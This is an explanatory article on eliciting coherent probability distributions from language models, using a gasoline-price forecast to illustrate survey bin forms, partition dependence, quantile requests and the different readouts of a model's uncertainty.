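# Eliciting coherent probability distributions over continuous outcomes from language models

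## Distributions, survey questions and what a language model can report

A probability distribution over an unknown number assigns a probability to every range of values the number might take. Elicitation means getting a forecaster to state such probabilities by a fixed procedure. Survey researchers and statisticians developed these procedures for people, and researchers now apply them to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Given a text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Someone who asks a model for next month's petrol price usually gets one number. Asking for the whole distribution also gives them an idea of how far off that number might be.

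In a tournament in early 2026, the online forecasting platform Metaculus asked AI bots to forecast the "US national average price for regular gasoline (dollars per gallon)" in April 2026, as reported by the US Energy Information Administration. That price is the outcome. Suppose two forecasters submit the following invented distributions. Both are normal distributions (bell curves) with a median of $4.00, which means each gives the price an equal chance of being above or below $4.00.

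| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Standard deviation | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| 5% quantile | $3.84 | $3.34 |
| 95% quantile | $4.16 | $4.66 |
| Probability of a price above $4.25 | 0.6% | 27% |

A delivery firm that will burn 100,000 gallons in April can buy a price cap for 3 cents a gallon, or $3,000 in all. For each gallon, the cap pays the firm the amount by which the national average price exceeds $4.25. A manager who is told only "$4.00" cannot decide whether to buy the cap, because the expected payout depends on how widely the forecast is spread. If the narrow forecast is right, the cap pays out about $20 on average, and the firm should not buy it. If the wide forecast is right, the average payout is about $6,500, more than twice the price of the cap.

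A single number is also ambiguous. In *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, the economist Charles Manski (2017) pointed out that forecasters who are simply told to "predict" inflation may answer with the mean, the median or the most likely value of their distribution, so two forecasters with identical beliefs can give different numbers. The gap between several people's forecasts doesn't measure their uncertainty either, although economists have often used it that way, because forecasters who are all very unsure can still all answer 2%. In Manski's example, the Bank of England's fan charts show how uncertain its policy committee is about inflation, while the US Federal Reserve publishes its policymakers' single forecasts, which show how far they disagree.

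### The terms, with the gasoline price as the example

Write Y for the April price. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x) = P(Y ≤ x), gives for each value x the probability that the price is at or below x. In the wide forecast F($4.00) is 0.50 and F($4.25) is 0.73, so the range between them has a probability of 23%. The density is the slope of the CDF, in probability per dollar. At $4.00 the wide forecast has a density of about 1 per dollar, which puts about 1% on the one cent around that price. The narrow forecast has a density of about 4 there, and puts 4% on the same cent. (A density can exceed 1, unlike a probability.)

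A quantile is the value at which the CDF reaches a given probability. The 5% quantile of the wide forecast is $3.34, because the price has a 5% chance of falling below that. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) uses the general definition, in which the quantile at level τ is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least τ. The central interval that holds a probability of α runs from the quantile at level (1 − α)/2 to the quantile at level (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.9, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles, which are $3.34 and $4.66 for the wide forecast.

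Spread is the width of a distribution, measured by its standard deviation or by the distance between two quantiles. The interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, is about 13 cents for the narrow forecast and 54 cents for the wide one. Resin and colleagues treat two forecasts as differing in spread if their central intervals have different lengths, and in location if the intervals are equally long but lie in different places. Adding 10 cents to every value in the narrow forecast changes its location without changing its spread.

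A set of stated probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one distribution. A forecaster who gives 30% to a price of at most $3.80, 40% to a price above $3.80 but no higher than $4.20, and 80% to a price of at most $4.20 is incoherent, because the first two probabilities should add up to the third but add up to only 70%. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can be certain of winning against a set of probabilities if and only if they are incoherent. Coherence is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) note in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150% is perfectly coherent.

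Calibration compares stated probabilities with what happens. If a calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of 50 events, about 40 of them should occur. For intervals, the comparison uses coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. About 90 of 100 intervals with a stated probability of 90% should contain the outcome. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. The central 90% interval of the narrow forecast is about a third of a dollar long, against $1.32 for the wide one, so the narrow forecast is sharper. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A forecaster who submits the same distribution of past prices every month may be well calibrated but nearly useless. Always submitting a two-cent interval produces sharp forecasts that are usually wrong. Scoring rules, which grade a distribution once the outcome is known, reward calibration and sharpness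 together.

The Metaculus question is about a national average, and uncertainty about an average differs from uncertainty about a single case. If a forecaster's distribution for the average has a standard deviation of 10 cents, and prices at individual stations scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 50 cents, then the right standard deviation for one station picked at random is √(0.10² + 0.50²), or about 51 cents, five times the figure for the average. More evidence about the oil market can reduce the 10 cents but not the scatter between stations. A model asked for "the distribution of gasoline prices in April" could reasonably give either distribution.

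### How economists and statisticians came to ask for probabilities

For most of the twentieth century, economists preferred to infer people's expectations from their choices rather than ask about them. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes their rule as believing what people do, not what they say. Manski objects that choices depend on both what people want and what they think will happen. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters took as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining selfish or fair preferences with one of three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Exactly half was the best offer for four of the six, including two selfish proposers.

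Sociologists asked about expectations in words rather than numbers. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether they are very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely to lose their job in the next twelve months. Manski objected that people differ in what they mean by "fairly likely", and that four options leave little room to express how uncertain they are. A percent chance has the same numerical scale for everybody. Researchers can also use the rules of probability to check whether one person's answers are consistent with each other, and can compare the answers with how often the events happen.

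F. Thomas Juster had already made the argument for consumer surveys in 1966. A consumer who says yes to "do you intend to buy a car?" presumably has a high enough probability of buying that yes is a better answer than no, so Juster asked for the probability. The answers predicted later purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did. Large surveys began to ask for percentages only in the 1990s. Respondents used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%, although sceptics had expected them to refuse or to say only 0, 50 or 100. For *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, Delavande and Manski asked members of a US survey panel before the election for the percent chance that they would vote, and that they would vote for each candidate. The percentages improved predictions of how people voted, compared with using their verbal answers alone.

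The case against verbal answers also applies to language models. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a 2026 study of 19 models, measured the probability each model attaches to eleven expressions of uncertainty. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but they disagreed widely about "possible" and attached higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people do. Numerical questions can be misunderstood too. In *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025) repeat the economist John Cochrane's warning that "expect" in everyday speech does not mean what it means in economics, where it refers to the mean of a distribution. A prompt meant to elicit a mean or a median should therefore name it.

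From the 1960s and 1970s on, statisticians had a more practical need for experts' judgments, as numerical inputs to decisions and to Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior distribution and updates it with data. At the same time, psychologists were finding that quick judgments of probability contain systematic errors. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes asking participants in his courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and for the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Participants who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. Their judgments had shifted towards the number in the first question, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Experts also tend to be overconfident. In some of the studies that O'Hagan reviews, intervals with a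 stated probability of 95% contained the true value perhaps as little as 65% of the time.

Formal protocols are designed to limit these errors. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator leads a group of experts through a fixed series of judgments towards a common distribution. Roger Cooke's method keeps the experts apart and gives more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. In the Delphi method, experts answer in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds.

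### A language model as the respondent

In *Had Enough of Experts?*, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues (2024) gave language models the questions from a published exercise in which six psychologists had provided distributions for typical effect sizes and correlations in their fields. The models' distributions for correlations had little in common with those of the psychologists, and telling a model to play an expert in one subfield or another made no noticeable difference. In a separate test across several subjects, how confident the distributions were depended more on the model than on the subject. These models were of the GPT-4 generation, so the numbers are dated, but giving a model the same task as a human expert is still the obvious design.

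The design also fails to use most of the advantages of questioning a language model. A model can answer the same question in thousands of sessions, each without access to the others, whereas O'Hagan needed two groups of people to detect anchoring because people remember the questions they have answered. A model also does not tire, and the experimenter can change only one phrase of the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers about stock returns from 15 models, and their standard set-up used a separate session for each question. In the 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots on the same prompt, and each bot submitted a combination of five forecasts.

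Running a thousand sessions with one model differs from surveying a thousand people because every session uses the same trained network, so an error learned in training will turn up in all of them. Repeating the question gives a precise estimate of what the model answers, but that may be far from what gasoline will cost.

With a person there is little to go on except the answer. With a model there are four ways to take a distribution, or readouts:

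- Stated in text. The model writes down probabilities for ranges of prices, or quantiles, and the researcher uses the numbers as written.
- Built from repeated answers. The model gives a single price in each of many sessions. If 27 out of 100 answers exceed $4.25, the readout puts 27% on a price above $4.25.
- Computed from token probabilities. The model computes a probability for every possible token before it writes one. If it writes numbers one character at a time, multiplying the probabilities of "4", ".", "1" and "0" as they follow one another gives the probability that the answer begins with 4.10. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), some vendors, OpenAI and DeepSeek among them, let users see these probabilities, though not for every sequence that the model could have written.
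- Predicted from activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained small additional networks to predict, from the activations of the model Llama-2-7B, the mean, the median and other quantiles of the next number it would write in a series.

The readouts measure different things. Piskorz and colleagues trained their networks to match 100 repeated answers, so their method is a faster way to estimate the distribution of repeated answers, not an independent check on it. Repeated answers are themselves subject to Manski's warning about single numbers. A model that writes its best guess of $4.00 in every session shows no spread, but it might still state the wide forecast if asked for a distribution.

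The spread of repeated answers also depends on a setting called temperature. The model gives each token k a score x_k, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula p_k = exp(x_k/T) / Σ exp(x_i/T), where T is the temperature. If a model has only two possible answers, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, these become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that a number that changes with the user's settings can hardly reflect what the model learned in training. They also suggest a way around the objection, which is to sample at the temperature used in training, typically 1, without excluding any tokens.

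Experiments have not settled which readout is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one comparison in which stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities from sampling, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement among repeated answers beat stated confidence. It finds that which readout does best can depend on the way of measuring, even when the answers stay the same. *U-Space* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence helps predict when a model will decline to answer, even after accounting for confidence computed from the model's probabilities. The two seem to carry different information, so averaging them may not be the right way to resolve their disagreement.

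### Whether there is a belief behind the answers

Suppose a model states the wide forecast in text, but its single-number answers in 100 sessions all lie within 20 cents of each other. It is not clear which of these is "the model's distribution". If the model has an underlying belief about the price, both are measurements of that belief, and one may be a poor measurement. If there are only responses to prompts, each distribution belongs to the procedure that produced it and can be right or wrong only about the price.

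Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for beliefs without looking inside the model. They consider talk of beliefs justified to the extent that it lets an observer predict what the system will do next. They took 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Each case concerned one yes-or-no fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf, and each model answered 16 different prompts about it. Some prompts asked how probable the fact was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

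Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, underlies all 16 answers. The stated probability scatters around z. The chance of a yes in a decision rises with z according to logit P(yes) = a + b·logit(z), where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)) and b is positive. For highly capable models, a value of z inferred from some answers helped a great deal in predicting the rest. Predictions of decisions from the stated probabilities alone ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and predicting probabilities from decisions worked about as well. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision worded differently.

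The same experiments suggest that a reported belief depends on the session as well as the model. For two models, Smolin and Wilder generated five separate pieces of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the session contained. A distribution from one session therefore estimates something different from an average over fifty sessions, which covers many pieces of reasoning.

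Keeling and Street, writing two years earlier, thought it plausible that language models have degrees of belief in the sense that people do, as inner states that cause behaviour, but found the evidence inconclusive. They added that the usual measurements could be wrong even if the beliefs were real. A report of confidence is a random draw from several that the model could have produced, and a network that has learned to imitate human writing would talk about its confidence whether or not it had such beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that token probabilities "concern the next token, not the strength of belief". After "the price will be", a model may give most of its probability to "about" or "around" and divide the rest between "4.10" and "$4.10", which are the same claim about gasoline. Andrews and Sarkar leave the matter open and treat coherence as a property of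 responses, which may or may not match any "true" belief.

The newer results answer part of this. Stated probabilities from capable models evidently do more than imitate a confident tone, since they predict what the same models decide when the question takes another form. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still refuse to call the common factor a belief. A more serious limit for price forecasts is that they studied only yes-or-no facts. A distribution contains a yes-or-no probability for every threshold (at most $3.50, at most $3.51 and so on), and a model could have a stable degree of belief at each of several thresholds without the full set forming a coherent distribution.

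Survey researchers have the same doubt about people. Manski wrote in 2017 that respondents' ability to answer in percentages does not show that they think in percentages. The same people will also give single numbers or verbal answers if a survey asks for them. When a formula has combined the judgments of several experts, O'Hagan asks, "Whose probability distribution is this?" No individual holds it, but people use such distributions anyway. A firm deciding on a price cap can likewise treat a language model, the prompt, the readout and the settings together as one forecaster with a track record. What the model believes matters again when the readouts disagree and there is no track record for choosing between them. In that case, the evidence so far favours the stated probabilities for capable models, though it comes from yes-or-no questions.

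For the gasoline price, we first ask the model for its distribution through one of the four readouts. We then check that the answers fit a single distribution, and vary the prompt to see how its format affects them. Next, we repair answers that conflict and combine those from several sessions. Finally, we test whether the spread grows and shrinks with the evidence in the prompt, and score the result against the published price.

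## Asking for the probability of each range

The usual way to get a distribution from a survey respondent is to list ranges of values, or bins, and ask for the probability of each. For the gasoline price, a form might offer five bins: below $3.60, $3.60 to $3.80, $3.80 to $4.00, $4.00 to $4.20, and above $4.20. If a language model answers 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%, adding these up from the left gives CDF values of 10%, 30%, 60% and 85% at the four edges between bins. The answers don't specify how the probability is distributed inside a bin, or how far the first and last bins extend.

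### The form in three surveys

The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks US households for the percent chance that inflation over the next 12 months will fall in each of ten bins. Five bins cover inflation (0% to 2%, 2% to 4%, 4% to 8%, 8% to 12%, and 12% or more), and five matching bins cover deflation, or falling prices. The ten answers must total 100% (Almuzara, Crump and colleagues, *Learning from survey density forecasts*). Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, uses the same bins in its household survey but lists them in the opposite order.

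The European Central Bank (ECB) asks about 60 professional forecasters a similar question every quarter. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) describes the survey's inflation bins. Until the third quarter of 2024 there were 14 bins, 12 of them half a percentage point wide and covering −1% to 5%. Since then there have been 13, with the inner edges moved by a quarter of a point and an open top bin starting at 4.8%. On average, the forecasters give some probability to nearly six bins, so they use the format to express uncertainty.

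About forty forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's US Survey of Professional Forecasters give single forecasts for 23 variables and bin probabilities for a few of them, including output growth, unemployment and inflation. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021) point out in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts* that most of the bin questions concern fixed events. A forecaster asked every quarter about inflation in the same calendar year should become more certain as the year goes on, even if the economy is no calmer. The April gasoline price is also a fixed event, so a forecast made in late April should be much narrower than one made in February.

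Statisticians who interview experts in person often use a "roulette" version of the question. The expert gets a fixed number of chips, say 20 worth 5% each, and stacks them in bins drawn on a board or a screen. The stacks form a histogram that the expert can rearrange. The total is always 100% once every chip is placed, but the smallest nonzero probability the expert can express is 5%. A text version for a language model would ask for a whole number of chips for each bin, adding up to 20.

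### Choosing the bins

Bins that are too wide hide the spread. The narrow gasoline forecast, with its median of $4.00 and standard deviation of 10 cents, puts about 48% in each of the two bins next to $4.00. A forecaster with half that standard deviation would put almost exactly 50% in each, so the two sets of answers would look nearly the same even though one distribution is twice as wide as the other. Narrower bins would show the difference, but they would make the form longer and fill it with many small probabilities.

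The position of the bins matters most when the outcome moves a long way. Between 2017 and 2019, US households assigned a probability of less than 7% to inflation of 12% or more, the top bin of the New York Fed's form. In March 2022 they assigned it more than a fifth, and the form didn't show whether they had inflation of 13% or 30% in mind. Later that year, the consensus inflation forecast of the ECB's professional forecasters was 5.01%, just inside the open top bin of their form. Survey organisers can respond by changing the bins. The Philadelphia Fed has regularly added or removed some, and Vansteenberghe reports that the ECB's open top bin has variously started at 3.5%, 4% and 5%.

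When the bins change, answers from before and after the change are no longer comparable. In 2014 the Philadelphia Fed halved the width of its inflation bins. Vansteenberghe finds that this accounts for a break in measured uncertainty that might otherwise be attributed to the Federal Reserve's announcement of a numerical inflation target in 2012. Anyone who tracks a language model's gasoline forecasts from month to month will have the same problem once the price leaves the range of the original bins and they have to be moved.

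The designer also has to decide whether the form enforces a total of 100%. In a US experiment with 1,301 people, the form asked respondents once to correct a wrong total, and 20 of them still submitted a wrong total. The usual fix is to divide each answer by the total, so 12% becomes 11.4% if the answers add up to 105%. A model that gives all the probabilities in one reply can adjust the last one to make them add up to 100%. This is convenient, but it hides incoherence that would show up if the designer asked about each bin in a separate session, which is how Andrews and Sarkar asked most of their questions about stock returns.

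### From bins to a median, a mean and a spread

The median of the gasoline forecast lies in the third bin, since the CDF goes from 30% at $3.80 to 60% at $4.00. To place it more exactly, one assumes that the probability is spread evenly within the bin. If a and b are the edges of the bin that contains the median, and C(a) and C(b) are the values of the CDF there, then

median = a + (b − a) · (0.5 − C(a)) / (C(b) − C(a)).

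Here this is 3.80 + 0.20 × (0.20/0.30), or about $3.93. Other quantiles can be calculated the same way unless they fall in an open bin, as the 5% and 95% quantiles of this forecast do.

The standard way to calculate the mean is to multiply the midpoint of each bin by its probability and add the results. An open bin has no midpoint until someone decides where it ends. If the bottom bin starts at $3.40 and the top bin ends at $4.40, the midpoints are $3.50, $3.70, $3.90, $4.10 and $4.30, and the mean is $3.93. If the top bin ends at $5.00 instead, its midpoint becomes $4.60 and the mean rises to about $3.98. The standard deviation, also calculated from the midpoints, is more sensitive and rises from 24 cents to 32 cents. The median doesn't change.

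Whether the delivery firm should buy the $3,000 price cap, which pays out above $4.25, depends on where the top bin ends. If the 15% probability in that bin is spread evenly up to $4.40, the expected payout is about $840, and the firm should not buy. If it is spread evenly up to $5.00, the expected payout is about $5,300, and the firm should buy. The model's answers are the same in both cases. A better form for this firm would have an edge at $4.25 and several bins above it.

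Researchers close open bins in different ways. Vansteenberghe ends the top bin of the ECB survey at 10.62%, the highest inflation rate in the euro area over the sample. Because forecasters put so much probability in that bin in 2022 and 2023, he still advises reading measured uncertainty for those years only as an order of magnitude. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, treat an open bin as twice as wide as its neighbour when they work with midpoints. They also fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, usually a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves bounded at both ends. For one group of US respondents, the average standard deviation was 3.8 percentage points using midpoints and 3.1 using fitted curves. Comparisons of spread between two models, or between a model and a group of people, should therefore use the same conversion for both.

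An analyst can also report limits on the mean instead of assuming how probability is spread within each bin. Placing each bin's probability at its lower edge gives the smallest mean that fits the answers, and placing it at the upper edge gives the largest. With the end bins closed at $3.40 and $4.40, the limits for the gasoline forecast are $3.83 and $4.03. A model that gives these five probabilities and a mean of $4.10 has given inconsistent answers, unless some of the probability in its top bin is for prices well above $4.40. Becker and colleagues applied the same kind of check to people and found that, on the standard form, 62% of respondents gave a single forecast within the limits for their mean.

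### How the bins change people's answers

The psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen gave the name partition dependence to a habit people have when they fill in such forms. They start from an even split over whatever bins they see, and then adjust too little towards what they know. A range of values therefore gets more probability when the form divides it into more bins. A simple formula expresses the idea. If someone's real probability for a range is p, and the form covers that range with k of its n bins, the stated probability is

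(1 − λ)·p + λ·k/n,

where λ is 0 for a person who ignores the layout and 1 for a person who splits the total evenly. Take a forecaster who believes there is a 15% chance of a gasoline price above $4.20, with λ = 0.3. On the five-bin form this person states 16.5%. If the top bin is split into three, the figure becomes 23%.

Becker and colleagues tested this and related effects on US residents in December 2021, when inflation was about 7%. Each person saw one of 13 versions of the New York Fed's form, with about 100 people per version. Some versions moved all the bin edges up or down by 4 or 12 percentage points. Others multiplied the edges by a constant, which made every bin wider or narrower.

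| Version of the form | Range of the closed bins | Average mean forecast | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −12% to 12% | 5.6% | 3.1 |
| Moved down by 12 points | −24% to 0% | −0.3% | 3.8 |
| Moved down by 4 points | −16% to 8% | 4.3% | 3.3 |
| Moved up by 4 points | −8% to 16% | 6.6% | 3.4 |
| Moved up by 12 points | 0% to 24% | 8.2% | 3.5 |
| A quarter of the width | −3% to 3% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
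| Half the width | −6% to 6% | 4.6% | 1.8 |
| Twice the width | −24% to 24% | 6.2% | 6.1 |
| Four times the width | −48% to 48% | 11.0% | 8.9 |

The most extreme figures partly reflect the conversion. On the form shifted down by 12 points, everything above zero was in one open bin, so someone who was sure of 7% inflation could only put 100% there, and the researchers had to guess what that meant. The probability of deflation needs no such guess, since zero was a bin edge on every shifted form. People put 9% on deflation with the standard form, 36% when the bins were shifted down by 12 points and 3% when they were shifted up by 12. The standard deviation changed even more between the narrow and wide bins because people used about six bins regardless of their width.

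In the remaining four versions, the researchers kept the overall range the same and split or merged bins near the centre. The standard form has six bins between −8% and 8%, and people put 68% of the probability there. Merging the six bins into two lowered that to 59%. Splitting each of the two bins between −2% and 2% in half raised the probability of that range from 13% to 17%, although the difference was only marginally significant. Putting the averages for the forms with 6, 8 and 12 bins into the formula gives a λ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

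The Bundesbank repeated two of the treatments with about 4,100 German households in June 2022. Moving the bins up by 4 points lowered the probability of deflation from 7.1% to 3.7%. Finer bins in the middle raised the probability of a rate between −2% and 2% from 5.7% to 8.8%, an increase of about half, as in the American sample. Resin and colleagues later separated the changes in these experiments into location and spread, and found that both went in the directions the researchers had registered in advance.

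The results may arise because people follow rules of thumb, such as preferring the middle of a scale. Or people may be learning from the form, since a central bank that puts zero in the middle presumably thinks inflation near zero is plausible. The shifted forms made no significant difference to the single forecast people gave afterwards. This favours rules of thumb, because people who had learned something about inflation should have changed that forecast too. However, shifting the form down by 12 points had a significantly larger effect than shifting it up by 12 points, which a fixed preference for the middle explains less easily. Financial literacy and education did little to reduce the effects.

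*Measuring inflation expectations* (2026), the journal version of the study, warns that the effect may produce spurious changes in reported uncertainty. One remedy is to give all bins the same width. Another is to centre the form on the respondent's own single forecast, as a survey by Turkey's central bank does. *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments in which bins closer to households' current expectations produced better answers. With a model, the forecast from one session could determine the bins in the next. But the layout would then pull the answers towards that forecast, so the distribution would no longer be an independent check on it.

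### Language models on survey forms

Several groups have had language models take the place of survey respondents, but mostly without using the bin questions. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) covers only the single forecasts. In that study, models played real members of the US panel, using descriptions based on public information such as their education and employers. The models also received the economic data available at the time and the panel's previous median forecasts. For output and unemployment, the simulated forecasts were more accurate than the human ones in 63% to 81% of the surveys from 1990 to 2023. The previous medians improved accuracy most. Leaving them out raised the errors for output by 53% to 757%, depending on the horizon, while leaving out the personal descriptions raised them by 4% to 15%.

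Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, did much the same for the ECB survey. They gave GPT-4o 2,368 descriptions of economists and asked for forecasts in each of 50 quarterly rounds. The median forecast was about as accurate as that of the human panel, and removing the descriptions made no measurable difference. The forecasts within a round hardly differed. For inflation in the following year, their standard deviation was typically 0.04 percentage points, against 0.24 for the human panel. Yet their median missed actual inflation by 0.95 points on average in the rounds up to 2023, and by 0.13 in the few later rounds that they could score. Taken as a probability distribution, the 2,368 answers would have been far too narrow. Asking GPT-4o to fill in the bins on the ECB's form could have shown whether it would state a wider distribution, but Iadisernia and Camassa leave that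 for future work.

In contrast, the summary of the US project reports that a simulated panel reproduces the disagreement among human forecasters. Hansen and colleagues used real people's careers rather than invented ones. Whichever result holds, Manski's objection to treating disagreement as uncertainty also applies to simulated people.

The Bank of England surveys members of the public. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had a GPT model answer the survey as a representative set of British people during the 2022 inflation surge. The prompt included recent inflation in food, restaurant, energy and other prices. This again produces a distribution across simulated people.

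*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, October 2026) includes the New York Fed's ten bins. It tests how well 13 models predict a household's next answer from the household's characteristics, its earlier answers and the state of the economy. Inflation probabilities are part of one of five tasks in which the answer is a set of probabilities. The score is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual probabilities in each bin. If a household answers with the 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15% of the gasoline example and the model predicts 20% for every bin, the distance is 0.15, because 15 points of probability are in the wrong bins. The distance is the same whether those points are one bin away from the correct bin or four.

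Claude Fable 5.1 scored an average of 0.139 over the five tasks, slightly better than a conventional statistical model trained on each task (0.141). But no language model did better than repeating the household's previous answer. In four of the tasks, 27% of the answers were exact repeats, and the models predicted that people would change their answers more often than they did. Huang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on household data. Training reduced its distance on those four tasks from 0.25 to 0.16, and averaging 16 predictions reduced it to 0.15.

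These scores measure how well a model predicts what people write on a form, which is a different skill from forecasting inflation. The two can conflict, because households put extra probability on ranges with many bins, and a model must do the same to get a perfect score on *HouseholdBench*. A firm that wants a good gasoline forecast would not want a model trained for that score unless the model stopped imitating people when asked for its own forecast.

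Filling in the form is probably one of the easier parts of the task for current models. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of how often each of 12 to 54 combinations of categories had occurred and asked for the probabilities. At least the larger models gave nearly exact answers. Models did much worse when they had to count raw observations themselves, and their accuracy could change when the same frequencies were assigned to different labels. A gasoline prompt that includes a long price history should therefore summarise it by bin.

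Rounding may be a bigger problem in the tails. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that models rating their confidence in an answer from 0 to 100 mostly use two or three values, such as 95 and 100. If a model rounds similarly on a bin form, a 2% chance of gasoline above $5.00 could become 0% or 5%, which would change the expected payout of the price cap.

### A test of shifted and split bins on models

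No published study appears to have shifted or split the numerical bins on a form given to a language model. The closest work, *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), tests models that use images to choose among listed options. It compares the probability a model gives to a merged option with the total it gives to the parts when they are listed separately. The two should be equal. For a model with 0.85 billion parameters, the average violation was 16 on a scale of 100 for questions on which the model was unsure, and 9 for those on which it gave one option a probability of at least 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task made the violations larger, while a training method designed for consistency reduced them. The models are small and the options are not ranges of a number, so these results show only that such errors are possible in neural networks.

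A direct test could use the gasoline question and four forms. Every session would contain the same evidence and one form.

| Form | Bin edges | Stated chance above $4.20 if λ = 0 | If λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.60, 3.80, 4.00, 4.20 | 15% | 16.5% |
| Top bin split in three | 3.60, 3.80, 4.00, 4.20, 4.40, 4.60 | 15% | 23% |
| Bottom bin split in three | 3.20, 3.40, 3.60, 3.80, 4.00, 4.20 | 15% | 15% |
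| Moved up by 40 cents | 4.00, 4.20, 4.40, 4.60 | 15% | 28.5% |

The figures assume that the model's real probability is 15%. The best comparison is between the two split forms, because both have seven bins and differ only in where the extra ones are. Under the formula, the gap between their answers is 2λ/7, so λ is 3.5 times the gap. If the model puts 8.6 percentage points more probability above $4.20 when the top bin is split than when the bottom bin is, λ is 0.3, at the lower end of the range for the American respondents. A gap near zero would mean that the model, unlike people, is not influenced by how many bins a range has. The moved form is a less specific test, because a tendency to favor the middle of the form would also raise its figure.

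The test should cover many outcomes, because a model might have learned a particular answer about gasoline. With 50 outcomes, four forms and 20 sessions for each combination, it needs 4,000 sessions. The analysis should average the gap within each outcome before comparing the 50 averages, because repeated sessions about the same price are not independent evidence of how the model treats bins in general.

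Two more conditions would help explain a positive result. In one, the prompt states that a computer chose the bin edges at random. If the gap disappears, the model had been treating the edges as a hint about likely prices, which is reasonable and easy to prevent. In the other, the prompt gives the model a complete distribution, such as a normal distribution with a mean of $3.93 and a standard deviation of 25 cents, and asks it only to fill in the form. Each bin then has one right answer, so a gap between the split forms would suggest that the model converts a known distribution into bin probabilities incorrectly. If the gap appears only when the model has to make its own forecast, and persists when the prompt says the edges are random, the model has the human habit. The remedy would be to vary the edges between sessions and average the resulting CDFs at the prices that matter, such as $4.25.

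## Asking for quantiles, intervals or a named distribution

On a bin form, the designer chooses the prices and the model supplies the probabilities. The designer can also fix the probabilities and ask for the prices, or ask the model to name a whole distribution. For the April gasoline price, the usual requests and some possible answers are:

- Quantiles. The prompt asks for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, and the model answers $3.50, $3.75, $3.92, $4.12 and $4.40.
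- An interval. The prompt asks for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the price, and the model answers $3.50 to $4.40.
- A named distribution. The prompt asks for a family of distributions and its parameters, and the model answers "lognormal, μ = 1.366, σ = 0.07". A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm.

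Asking for quantiles doesn't suggest any prices to the model, so no bin edges can influence the answer or need to be moved when the price leaves their range. The same prompt works for gasoline, rainfall or unemployment. However, the model has to find the price that matches a probability, which is hard in the tails, and nothing in the format stops it from giving a 25% quantile above the median. The answers also leave 10% of the probability outside the outermost quantiles and don't show how far it extends.

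An interval is the easiest answer to check later, because the outcome either falls inside it or doesn't. But it gives only two numbers. A range with a 1% chance of a lower price and a 9% chance of a higher one is also a 90% interval, so the prompt should ask for 5% on each side. Even then, the interval doesn't determine the median, which is $3.95 if the distribution is symmetric in dollars and $3.92 if it is symmetric in logarithms.

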